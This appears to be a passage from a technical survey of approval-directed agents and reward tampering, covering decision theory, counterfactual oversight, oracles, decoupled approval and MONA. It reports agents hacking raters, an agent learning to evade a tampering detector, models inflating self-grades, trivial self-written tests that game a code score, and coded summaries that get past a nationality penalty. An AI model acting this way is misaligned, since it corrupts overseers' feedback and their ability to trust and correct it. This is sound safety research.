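Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. The choice can't change what is in the opaque box, so a causal decision theorist uses the same probability q of finding the million for both actions. Taking only the opaque box has an expected value of $1,000,000q, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so they take both. In symbols, evidential decision theory maximises E[U | a], the expected utility given action a. Causal decision theory maximises E[U | do(a)], where do(a) means that something outside the situation sets the action to a, so the action is no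 longer evidence about its own causes.

The distinction also affects Self-AIXI. Wyeth and colleagues point out that one formula in the original paper averages over the candidate policies without first updating their weights on the action being considered, which they think was probably unintended. With that formula, Self-AIXI would roughly follow causal decision theory, one step at a time, rather than evidential decision theory.

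Whether the agent on the island jumps can depend on the formula. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that it is bold, meaning that it jumps 90% of the time and then swims. Otherwise it is timid, meaning that it jumps 10% of the time and then sinks. Without the update, its chance of swimming after a jump is 20%, so it stays. With the update, jumping is evidence that it is bold, so the chance rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 69%, and it jumps.

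Arthur holds Hugh's condition fixed even when Arthur's own action would change it, so its rule matches neither causal nor evidential decision theory. HACK causes Hugh to be hacked, so a causal agent and an evidential agent aiming for a high rating would both expect 1.0 from HACK and 0.9 from NULL.

The two theories give different answers if a copy of Arthur does the hacking. Suppose Arthur's connection to Hugh is down, but an identical copy is making the same choice and can still reach Hugh. A causal agent can't affect the copy, so it uses the same probability p that Hugh is hacked for both actions, and its predictions are exactly Arthur's. An evidential agent treats its choice of HACK as evidence that the copy has chosen HACK too, so it again compares 1.0 with 0.9 and hacks.

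Meulemans and colleagues build their agents on evidential reasoning because it lets similar agents cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy, such an agent can expect the copy to cooperate if it cooperates itself. Meulemans and colleagues also note that today's prediction models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow for interventions. So a designer who uses such a model to predict the rating that will follow an action is likely to get an evidential answer, even without having chosen that decision theory.

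### Whose decision theory governs

An overseer who scores actions by their expected value also needs a decision theory, and it may differ from the agent's. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) shows that what the overseer sees before giving the score determines which of the two theories the agent's behaviour follows. Oesterheld's agent tries to maximise the score it will actually receive, so it is closer to a one-step reward maximiser than to Arthur.

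Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem and the overseer sees how much money it got. She scores the result by the money, and knowing which boxes the agent took would tell her nothing more. Causal and evidential overseers therefore give the same score. The key step in the proof is the law of total expectation, which states that the average of the estimates you expect to make after seeing more evidence equals your present estimate. If R is the score, U the utility and O what the overseer observes, an evidential agent's expected score is

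E[R | a] = E[ E[U | a, O] | a ] = E[U | a].

For a causal agent, the same steps with do(a) give E[U | do(a)]. Each agent ends up maximising utility by its own decision theory.

Now suppose somebody secretly invests the money in something the overseer values, and she sees only which boxes the agent took. An evidential overseer scores taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000. A causal overseer who thinks there is a 50% chance that the million is there scores them at 500,000 and 501,000. The agent knows how the overseer scores and picks the action with the higher score.

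The agent's own theory makes no difference here, because the action affects the score only through the overseer's calculation. She may have private information, but it is independent of the action. Treating the action as evidence and treating it as an intervention therefore lead to the same expected score:

E[R | do(a)] = E[R | a].

Oesterheld gets this step from one of Judea Pearl's rules for reasoning with causal diagrams. The full set of results for Newcomb's problem is:

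| Agent | Overseer | Overseer sees the payoff | Overseer sees only the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Causal | Evidential | Both boxes | One box |
| Evidential | Causal | One box | Both boxes |
| Evidential | Evidential | One box | One box |

A causal overseer who sees only the action agrees that, once the agent has taken one box, the most accurate estimate of its winnings is $900,000. But if she scores accurately, she trains the agent to take one box, which she considers a mistake. To train it to take both boxes, she has to give scores she believes are inaccurate.

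Oesterheld advises designers who want to leave decision theory to the overseer to have her give the rating before she makes any new observations. Christiano suggested this in 2014, without a proof, while arguing against fixing such choices in advance. Early ratings are less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning. The rule also excludes late corrections, such as the one for the duplicate payment. If the overseer judges by both the action and its results, designers have to get both decision theories right.

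These results cover single decisions by an agent that has already learned how its world works. They also assume that the agent's action can't change how the overseer calculates the score. HACK does change this, so the overseer must still be the person the designers chose for early ratings to determine whose decision theory the agent's choices follow.

### What a learner can settle on

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues add learning, which Oesterheld left out. They study environments that respond to an agent's policy as well as to its individual actions. For example, other drivers cut off a self-driving car more often if it is known to be cautious, even on a day when it happens to drive aggressively.

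Their learners are value-based. They estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly take the one with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, and its estimates become accurate, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the policy ever takes is a best action given that the agent follows the policy. Otherwise another action would eventually have a higher estimate, and the learner would move to it.

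A ratifiable policy can be a poor one. In one version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box with probability x earns an average of 10x when it takes one box and 10x + 5 when it takes both. Taking both earns 5 more for any x, so the only ratifiable policy is to always take both, which earns 5, even though always taking one box would earn 10.

If the environment responds smoothly to the policy, a ratifiable policy always exists, but the learner may be unable to reach it. For example, the office user looks forward to a summary and is then disappointed by it. If the assistant sends summaries with probability p, and this is also the chance that she has just read one, a summary is worth 0.8 − 0.5p and an apology is worth 0.6. The only ratifiable policy sends a summary 40% of the time. A learner can't settle on this policy if it always takes the action with the higher estimated value,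 apart from increasingly rare experiments.

Bell and colleagues also prove conditions on how often such a learner takes each action in the long run. Here, these conditions imply that the learner will apologise almost all the time, provided the frequencies settle at all and it keeps trying both actions under its usual policies. Learners that randomise more smoothly can often settle on a mixed policy if they become decisive slowly enough, but Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem where even these learners provably fail to settle.

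HACK and NULL fit this framework if many copies of Arthur share one Hugh. Whether Hugh is hacked when he rates an action then depends on how often the copies hack overall, and hardly at all on the action he is rating. If they hack with probability p, NULL is worth 0.9 − 0.7p and HACK is worth 0.1 + 0.9p, as in Arthur's predictions. The ratifiable policies are never hacking, always hacking, and hacking half the time. Bell and colleagues find the same pattern in a game where two players do well only if they choose the same action. Hacking half the time is unstable for the same reason Arthur's forecast of 0.5 was, so which of the other two policies the learner settles on depends on its early experience.

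Bell and colleagues mention that a learner could avoid the failures they describe by estimating the value of whole policies instead of single actions. In Newcomb's problem, that would lead it to take one box. Here it would be dangerous. A policy of hacking with probability p has an average rating of

(1 − p)(0.9 − 0.7p) + p(0.1 + 0.9p) = 0.9 − 1.5p + 1.6p²,

which is 0.9 if the copies never hack and 1.0 if they always do. A learner that compared whole policies would choose to hack every time. With gloomy Hugh, who gives HACK only 0.3 after a hack, it would choose never to hack, while a learner that compares actions could still get stuck on hacking.

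The policy of never hacking is ratifiable only because Hugh's condition doesn't depend on the particular action he is rating. If a single Arthur takes HACK and the Hugh it has just hacked gives the rating, HACK is worth 1.0 and NULL is worth 0.9, whatever the policy. The only ratifiable policy is then to always hack, and a value-based learner that settles with accurate estimates will settle on it.

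## Rating an action other than the one taken

A learner can be entirely right about the ratings it receives and still settle on hacking. The NULL and HACK example has four ratings, but a learner that gets ratings only for its own actions sees two of them, the 0.9 that unhacked Hugh gives NULL and the 1.0 that hacked Hugh gives HACK. It never sees the 0.1 that unhacked Hugh would give HACK, or the 0.2 that hacked Hugh would give NULL. Every label it gets has the form V(h(a), a), the quantity a one-step reward maximiser maximises, so more labels only make its estimate of that quantity more precise.

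Uesato and colleagues prove a version of this for tampering that adds a fixed amount L to every rating. Suppose the overseer prefers one action to another by a margin g, but choosing the worse action increases the probability of reaching a state where the tampering takes effect by D. A learner trained on ratings of its own actions then comes to prefer the worse action if L is greater than g / D. For example, the office user prefers an apology to a summary by 0.1. If a summary makes it 50 percentage points more likely that she is in a generous mood when she rates, the learner comes to prefer the summary if that mood adds more than 0.2 to her ratings.

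The learner therefore needs ratings that an action's own effects haven't reached.

### Reviewing a proposal before anything happens

Christiano's simplest suggestion was to have Hugh rate each action as though it hadn't happened, so that the labels become V(0, a). This takes no extra work, and it may work when the overseer knows what has influenced her. For example, the office user can try to ignore the glowing summary she has just read. But Hugh has to follow the instruction after the action has affected him, and if HACK has made him want to give it a 1, he will enter a 1.

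It is safer to get the rating first. In *Concrete approval-directed agents* (2016), Christiano describes a protocol with two learning programs, A and B:

1. A proposes an action. In 99% of cases the system carries it out without any review.
2. In the other 1%, B examines the proposal and decides whether to challenge it. If B doesn't, the system carries it out.
3. If B does, a human operator scores both the proposal and the challenge as +1 or −1. The system discards the proposal and asks A for another.

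The operator can consult assistants built in the same way, except that B examines all of *their* proposals. A learns only from scored proposals, so training favours whatever would score best if the operator reviewed it. The system never carries out a scored proposal, so a proposal can't raise its own score through its effects on the world. If Hugh hasn't already been hacked, he gives HACK 0.1 and NULL 0.9, no matter how often A expects to hack.

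An earlier post by Christiano, *human in the counterfactual loop*, explains that the operator reviews few decisions because machines make many of them quickly, while human time is expensive and human answers are slow. But the unreviewed decisions can still affect the operator. If A hacks 1% of the time, the chance of at least one hack in 99 unreviewed actions is 63%. If the effect lasts, Hugh may then be in condition h = 1 before he sees the next proposal.

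The operator also has to look at the proposal. If HACK means showing Hugh an argument, describing the proposal to him may be enough to hack him. He then rates it 1.0, against 0.9 for NULL, and the learner gets the same two ratings as before. Christiano calls the requirement that A can't undermine its evaluation "soundness". He distinguishes attacks that an operator can recover from, such as a lie that an assistant then rebuts, from attacks that the operator can't recover from, such as a threat or a break-in that registers approval before B can object. Practice runs could reveal some of these attacks, but only if the operator can tolerate letting them succeed once.

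Christiano had earlier recommended running every output through a slightly less intelligent filter before the operator saw it. He withdrew the advice because A and B might communicate with the filter implicitly, and said that this might be a "bad omen of surprises to come".

Rating before acting also has a practical drawback. The operator has to rate a proposal without seeing its results, so the learner has to explain why the proposal is good. Training a program to fly a drone is much easier when the training is based on how well the drone flies than when the program has to justify each motor command to a person.

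### Training on answers nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a setup in which no one reads the answer given by an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. As a worst case, the paper assumes that the oracle wants to escape and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it.

Each time someone asks a question, there is a small probability of an "erasure", which they call E. After an erasure no person ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true outcome and scores the answer against it. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward is

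R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer and S is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − o)². A persuasive answer earns nothing when people read it, and it can't persuade anyone when they don't. The oracle does best by answering E[F | E], the value it expects if nobody reads the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. The profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody read the predictions. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on the unread predictions but not on the ones people read.

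A prediction of 10.5 for the same company would have been self-fulfilling, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Training on published predictions could have led the network to predict 10.5. If the network is trained on predictions nobody reads, its forecasts can't influence the outcomes it learns from, but a forecast that is then published is wrong because people's reading it changes the outcome.

The design needs an automatic judge that the oracle can't manipulate, but approval has to come from a person. One way around this is to have the oracle predict a person's behaviour and, on a few random occasions, compare the prediction with what the person does without seeing it. A forum post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, points out that Christiano's "counterfactual oversight" applies this design to imitating a human. In *Counterfactual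 oversight vs. training data*, Christiano argues that the idea is less odd than it looks, and that its analysis carries over more or less directly to ordinary supervised learning.

People's actions after an erasure can also spoil the arrangement. If they ask a second oracle the same question, the first one is predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. If they ask whether a treatment works, they have to test it even when they never see the prediction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model world that the oracle plans in, so nobody has to withhold real answers.

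Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle to a list of answers that people believe are harmless, which resembles Christiano's advice to keep actions small. But answers that are harmless individually may be harmful in combination. Two oracles that each choose from 32 short messages can produce 1,024 pairs, and nobody has checked the pairs.

### When a learner can't steer what it learns

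An example shows the purpose of these designs. If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the reward itself. If it is told to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope had nobody turned the agent on, writing a note gains it nothing, because the note is not evidence of what that reward would have been.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, which supplied the term "unriggable", uses this example and defines a stronger condition as well. A learning process is "uninfluenceable" if the correct reward function R depends only on the environment μ, and the agent's history h matters only as evidence about which environment it is in:

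P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

An unriggable process only has to keep the *average* reward function that the agent expects to learn the same, whatever policy the agent follows.

The paper's running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is worth 10 to a child who should be a banker, and medicine is worth 1 to a child who should be a doctor. If the parents always agree, the answer is settled before the child asks, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it chooses its own reward function by choosing whom to ask, and the process is riggable. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, each parent says "banker" half the time, so choosing whom to ask doesn't change the average. But when the parents disagree, the result still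 depends on which one the child asks, so the process is unriggable but influenceable.

An unriggable process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the rewards but not the colours. The two reward functions remain equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But the program still makes the swap, because it will then be rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

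Riggable processes are worse, because an agent may accept a guaranteed loss in order to steer them. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under either reward function, a child who knows both parents' answers still asks her and gets 9 instead of 1. The paper proves that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions produces such a loss. In a small grid world, an agent that knew both parents would say "doctor" avoided asking them. While the career was undecided, it could collect the banker's money and credit itself with 4.9, although its score under the correct reward function was −0.1. An agent that used the answer it would have received under a fixed default policy went directly to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

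The paper also shows how to make any learning process uninfluenceable with a default policy of this kind. The office assistant would learn from the ratings the user would have given if the assistant had followed some harmless routine. Somebody has to specify the routine in advance, and the learner has to predict its results correctly. The paper concludes that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. That makes it hard to prevent rigging while leaving Hugh free to enter any rating at any time, which is the freedom that let the office user correct the duplicate payment.

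### Drawing the query separately

Decoupled approval, the training method of Uesato and colleagues, needs neither a review before each action nor an unread answer. The learner takes one action and asks about another. In its simplest form, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Set the policy's parameters θ to zero.
2. Repeat the remaining lines at every step.
3. Observe the current state s.
4. Draw an action a from the policy π and take it. Independently, draw a query k from the same policy.
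5. Receive the next state and a rating of k, which the effects of a may have corrupted.
6. Replace θ by θ + α · rating · ∇ log π(k | s).

In line 6, α sets the size of the change, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make k more likely. A high rating therefore makes the policy choose k more often. If k were always the action just taken, this would be ordinary policy-gradient training. The query and the action only have to be drawn independently, so they may still match by chance.

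Uesato and colleagues compare separate draws to a system that describes each action to a supervisor and waits for a score before acting. That system would also keep an action from corrupting its own rating, but it would need a person present at every step. With separate draws, the supervisor can give the score later.

The proof covers tampering that adds the same offset c to the rating of any query. Let δ(s, k) be the true rating. The average update is then proportional to

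E[(δ(s, k) + c) · ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The last term splits into a product because c depends on the action, and the action is independent of the query. Its second factor is zero:

Σ_k π(k | s) · ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ_k ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0,

since the probabilities always add up to 1 and their total can't change. What remains is the update that the learner would have received on average without any tampering.

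The office example illustrates the cancellation with numbers. The user rates a summary 0.5 and an apology 0.6, and adds 0.2 to either if she has read a summary. The assistant chooses each with probability one half, and increasing its single parameter θ makes a summary more likely. Leaving out the factor α, a query raises θ by half the rating if it is about a summary and lowers θ by half the rating if it is about an apology.

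| Action taken | Query | Rating | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary | 0.7 | +0.35 |
| Summary | Apology | 0.8 | −0.40 |
| Apology | Summary | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Apology | Apology | 0.6 | −0.30 |

All four rows are equally likely, so the average change is −0.025 and the assistant learns to apologise. If she rated only the action taken, the middle two rows would never occur. The average change over the other two is +0.025, so the assistant would learn to flatter her.

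The cancellation holds only on average. If reading a summary added 10 to her ratings instead of 0.2, the average change would still be −0.025, but individual changes could exceed 5, and the assistant would need far more ratings to find the right direction.

Independent draws don't always prevent manipulation. Uesato and colleagues tested a version based on Q-learning, which estimates a rating for each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. In their test, the learner chose between a good action that deserved a 1 and a bad one that deserved a 0, but taking the bad one added 10 to the next rating. Although the learner drew its action and query separately at each step, it favoured the bad action almost all the time.

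The two draws were linked because both depended on the learner's changing estimates. While the bad action had the higher estimate, the learner usually took it and usually asked about it, so it tended to ask about the bad action when ratings were inflated. When the good action moved ahead, the learner usually took and asked about that one, without the extra 10, and the good action's estimate fell again. Uesato and colleagues fixed this by making updates larger for questions the learner was less likely to ask. They prove that, with this correction, the differences between the estimates converge to the differences between the true ratings.

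### An experiment with movable blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in *REALab*, a simulated world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) designed for studying tampering. Most simulators deliver a reward to the agent through a channel it can't tamper with. In REALab, the feedback is the distance between two blocks on the ground, which the agent can push or throw. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts every later reading too.

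The agent had to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lay behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ended the episode, so the best plan was to gather the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

A neural network, not a human, supplied the approval ratings. It had already been trained on the task with the true rewards, and it scored how much better each queried action was than the average action. It didn't penalise tampering. The results are averages over two random seeds, measured over 5,000 episodes after training.

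| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, uncorrected | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, corrected | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, delivered securely | 6% | 14.8 |

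The agent with secure rewards gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate was presumably accidental. Decoupled policy gradients matched that rate. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between seeds for every method except standard reinforcement learning, where they varied by 20 points across three seeds. The drop from 18% to 6% is therefore probably real on this task, although two seeds are very few.

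Most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from replacing rewards with approval, before any decoupling. The approval agents maximised only their next rating, so they had no reason to seek out blocks. They tampered when blocks lay on their way to the apples, throwing one and then returning to the apples. Approval also gave them a much more informative signal than rewards, because the approval network's ratings already reflected how valuable each action was. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of this signal from the benefit of maximising only the next rating.

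The detector was another neural network, trained on examples of tampering and normal behaviour. It penalised suspected tampering and ended the episode when it put the probability of tampering above one half. It caught every tampering episode by a standard agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and tampered without triggering a shutdown in 46% of episodes. The decoupled agents had no comparable incentive to get past a detector. Uesato and colleagues suggest using decoupling and a detector together.

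The decoupled questions would be harder for a human overseer than for the network, because she would have to imagine what would have followed from an action the agent didn't take. The blocks are also a poor model of a person who changes her mind, because moving them can change the number that reaches the agent but can't make the approval network rate tampering more favourably.

### When tampering favours the action rated

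The proof fails for what Uesato and colleagues call "self-aggrandizing actions". Taking such an action raises the ratings of queries about that action in particular. HACK is an example, because hacking Hugh raises his rating of HACK and lowers his rating of NULL. Uesato and colleagues leave the consequences to future work. The following derivation isn't theirs, but it needs only their update rule.

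Let p be the probability that the policy takes HACK, and suppose that a hack wears off before the next step. Because the query is independent of the action, Hugh is hacked with probability p whichever query he is rating. The expected label for query k is therefore

(1 − p) · V(0, k) + p · V(1, k).

This is Christiano's formula for Arthur's prediction, with the policy's actual rate of hacking in place of the forecast. As before, let A be unhacked Hugh's preference for NULL and B hacked Hugh's preference for HACK. If a single parameter θ sets the odds of hacking, its average change is

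α · p(1 − p) · [p · B − (1 − p) · A].

The bracket is negative when p is below the threshold p*, which is 0.5 with the original ratings, and positive when p is above it. Training therefore moves on average towards never hacking or always hacking, depending on which side of the threshold it starts. Decoupling makes training follow Christiano's rule, so it has the same two self-confirming outcomes.

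Decoupling still helps in the original example. Without it, the bracket would be V(1, HACK) − V(0, NULL) = 0.1 for any p, and training would lead to hacking from every starting point. With gloomy Hugh, ordinary training does better because it moves away from hacking wherever it starts, while decoupled training moves towards hacking if it starts above his threshold of 89%.

A policy with thousands of possible actions usually starts with a very small probability for any one of them, so Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantee could survive self-aggrandizing actions as long as the policy is unlikely enough to select them at each step. But the effect of a hack may last. If Hugh stays hacked for 100 ratings, the chance that he is hacked at any given rating is 1 − (1 − p)^100, where p is the probability that the policy selects the hack at each step. This chance passes 50% once p is above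 0.7%. Milder manipulation needs an even lower probability. The user who came to regard summaries as essential had a threshold of 25%, and if she keeps that view for 100 ratings, the assistant reaches the threshold by sending summaries 0.3% of the time.

The derivation also assumes that Hugh isn't affected by the query itself. If reading about HACK is enough to hack him, a query about HACK always gets a rating of 1.0, and separate draws don't help.

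### Tests with language models

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of decoupled approval on a language model. The closest study is *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, in which Africa and Ting (2025) trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to do a task and then grade their own work. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an external measure of accuracy. The prompts were identical, so a difference in grading could only come from whether the grade determined the reward.

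On one-sentence news summaries, models whose grades for their own summaries set their reward overrated them by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for a model trained on the external measure alone. When the grade had no effect on the reward, the models still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, which Africa and Ting attribute to ordinary overconfidence. The inflation was much smaller on film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral-7B inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the sums right, so a model can learn to do a task well and also to inflate its grades.

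This is a much easier case than Hugh's. Africa and Ting could stop the grade from affecting the reward because they could measure accuracy independently. Decoupled approval is meant for cases where all feedback passes through a judge that the learner can influence. They also warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even if it isn't rewarded for it, for example to affect whether its developers deploy it. *MONA* has a similar gap, since it rules out approval based on observed results but leaves an incentive to manipulate the approver within a single step.

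Another option is to give the model better evidence about the channel. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) puts language models in the corrupted-reward setting of Everitt and colleagues and gives them one verified record of how the channel has behaved. The models were better at recognising that a channel was corrupt than that it was honest. The paper also reproduces an earlier finding that models can state the right reasoning and still act greedily.

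Choosing the query independently also does not determine which queries the policy will ever produce. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a language model whose good answers mentioned "AI" and whose poor answers didn't. Judges picked the better answers. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer contained the word, and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. Standard training on these preferences raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%, although the judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the answer *without* the word in 79% of cases when the content was otherwise similar. The researchers also tried having the language model write up to sixteen answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, instead of training the language model further. This also made brand promotion and statements favouring the model's own survival more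 common.

Nothing in this experiment changed how the judge rated answers. The ratings were sound, but they never covered a good answer without the word, because the model hardly ever wrote one. Decoupled approval also draws its queries from the policy, so it would miss these answers too, and someone else would have to write them. Hahm and colleagues instead tried special reward models and repeated rounds of training, and found that none of them removed the bias without making the answers worse.

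## Judging one step at a time

In the experiment with movable blocks, most of the improvement came before any decoupling, from agents that learned from approval and maximised only their next rating. This kind of training, called myopic optimisation, adjusts each action according to only that action's immediate score.

In the NULL and HACK example, judging one step at a time removes the incentive to start hacking. Suppose Hugh rates each action before it takes effect, and the effect of a hack lasts. The first HACK gets 0.1 because it hasn't affected Hugh yet, but every later HACK gets 1.0. NULL gets 0.9 each time if the agent never hacks. Over ten steps, hacking totals 0.1 + 9 × 1.0 = 9.1 and NULL totals 9.0, so an agent trained on the total learns to hack if it has at least ten steps. An agent trained on each rating separately compares 0.1 with 0.9 at the first step and takes NULL, however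 many steps follow.

Myopic training removes the agent's motive to start hacking Hugh, but it doesn't help once he has been hacked. If the agent hacks him by accident while exploring, HACK then gets 1.0 and NULL gets 0.2, so training reinforces the hacking.

### Foresight from the overseer

Ignoring later scores also removes the learner's incentive to do work that only helps later. An office assistant trained this way has no reason to draft a contract today that will save its user a week next month, unless today's score reflects the saving. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), in which the score for each step includes the overseer's judgment of how useful that step will be later.

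In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation s_i learns to take the action a_i that maximises

r(s_i, a_i) + E[γ · r(s_(i+1), a_(i+1)) + γ² · r(s_(i+2), a_(i+2)) + …],

where r is the reward and γ is the discount per step. Under MONA, it learns to take the action that maximises

r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i).

Here r_I is the immediate reward for the action, such as a point in a game. The approval r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training takes the future into account only as far as the overseer did when she gave her approval.

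This works only if the approval doesn't depend on what the action led to. The overseer can ask the agent to explain itself, or spend thousands of hours researching the likely consequences, but she can't wait to see what happens. MONA therefore excludes late corrections such as the one for the duplicate payment.

In return, she doesn't have to recognise an exploit to avoid rewarding it. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is supposed to make money and discovers that it can send ransomware, but its developers scan outgoing code and catch the malware. An agent trained on its total reward, with a penalty whenever the scan finds something, might learn to compress the code first so that the scan misses the malware. Under MONA, the agent earns nothing for compressing the code at that step, because an overseer who has never thought about compression sees no reason to rate it above leaving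 the code alone.

### What each agent has an incentive to control

*MONA* states the difference as a theorem about diagrams in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to something that counts towards its score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and each state affects a reward that counts towards the score. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every state and reward that follows its action.

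Under MONA, the relevant chains end at the current step, so the agent has an incentive to control the current state, the immediate reward and the current approval, but no later state or reward. The proof takes only a few lines because the diagram already includes the key assumption that no arrow leads from later events back to the current approval. That assumption fails if the overseer waits to see results before giving approval.

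Farquhar and colleagues state that the theorem does not remove the agent's incentive to manipulate whoever gives the current approval, for instance by making a rater believe that an action will turn out well. Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, can happen in a single step, so MONA does not address it.

### How much fits into one step

What the agent can do to its rater therefore depends on how much it can do in a single action, which is why Christiano wanted actions to be small. If the agent can seize Hugh's terminal in one action, training on one action at a time doesn't discourage the attack.

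According to a post about *MONA*, single steps are likely to be safer than long plans because they offer fewer ways to undermine the evaluation and can do less damage. Over many steps, an agent can also move gradually into situations no human has experienced, where people are less able to judge its actions.

Very short steps make it harder to learn anything ambitious. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), a podcast interview with one of the method's developers, Lindner recommends the longest step in which the model couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. For example, developers might let a research agent work for an hour and then judge its approach, whereas ordinary training would let it work for a day and judge the result. A more capable model can do more harm in an hour, so the safe step gets shorter as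 models improve. Farquhar and colleagues say the step may have to be very short for strongly superhuman systems, and nobody knows how short.

Developers can also keep the steps small but count the rewards from the next few, up to some horizon. A longer horizon usually makes an agent both more capable and more dangerous, but not always. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts only the next reward takes the first path, for a total of 91. An agent that counts the next two compares −9 with 9 and takes the second path, for a total of −91. An agent that counts all three takes the first path. An agent with a short horizon can find an exploit by accident in the same way, if the first move towards it happens to look good. Farquhar and colleagues therefore do not guarantee that MONA prevents exploits that take several steps, although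 they consider finding one by accident much less dangerous than searching for one.

### Easy tests and coded summaries

Two of the three experiments in *MONA* used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two-step tasks. Both training methods used the same scores and differed only in whether the first step got credit for the score on the second.

In the first experiment, the model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote code to pass its own tests. Another language model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem. The code's score was the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The test score counted a tenth as much as the code score, so under ordinary training the model had a strong reason to write tests that were correct and very easy to pass. (The researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer, because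 it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.)

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was doing this. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, it tended to write code that returned a constant. The MONA agent wrote varied tests and called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training scored higher than MONA on the model's own tests but lower on good tests that the researchers had held back.

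Filan asked why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests too, since these are correct and should have scored as well as any others at the first step. Lindner answered that the language model scoring the tests probably gave slightly higher scores to thorough ones, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The researchers didn't run a version that scored correctness alone. Lindner thinks a slightly biased rater is a fair stand-in for a person, who would also find ten identical tests odd. But the result then depends partly on the rater's bias, because MONA removes the incentive to write easy tests without adding one to write good tests.

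It also left an exploit that the model could carry out entirely within the second step. The model could write code that checks for each test input in turn and returns the expected answer. It sometimes did this, and the length penalty was meant to keep the exploit from increasing the reward.

For the second experiment, the researchers generated loan applicants and labelled each one "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise. They then flipped 30% of the labels at random and made every applicant now labelled "accept" Welsh and every other applicant English. Cash flow therefore predicted the label 70% of the time, while nationality always predicted it. The model first summarised the application, with a penalty for any hint of nationality, and then decided from the summary alone. The reward was 1 if the decision matched the label and −1 otherwise, so the best possible average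 without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4, while its average penalty for mentioning nationality stayed below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers changed only the applicant's nationality, the agent's score fell sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality. The tone of its summaries conveyed the nationality without mentioning it. For one applicant, who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the agent described a very low debt-to-income ratio when she was Welsh and warned of very little disposable income when she was English. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

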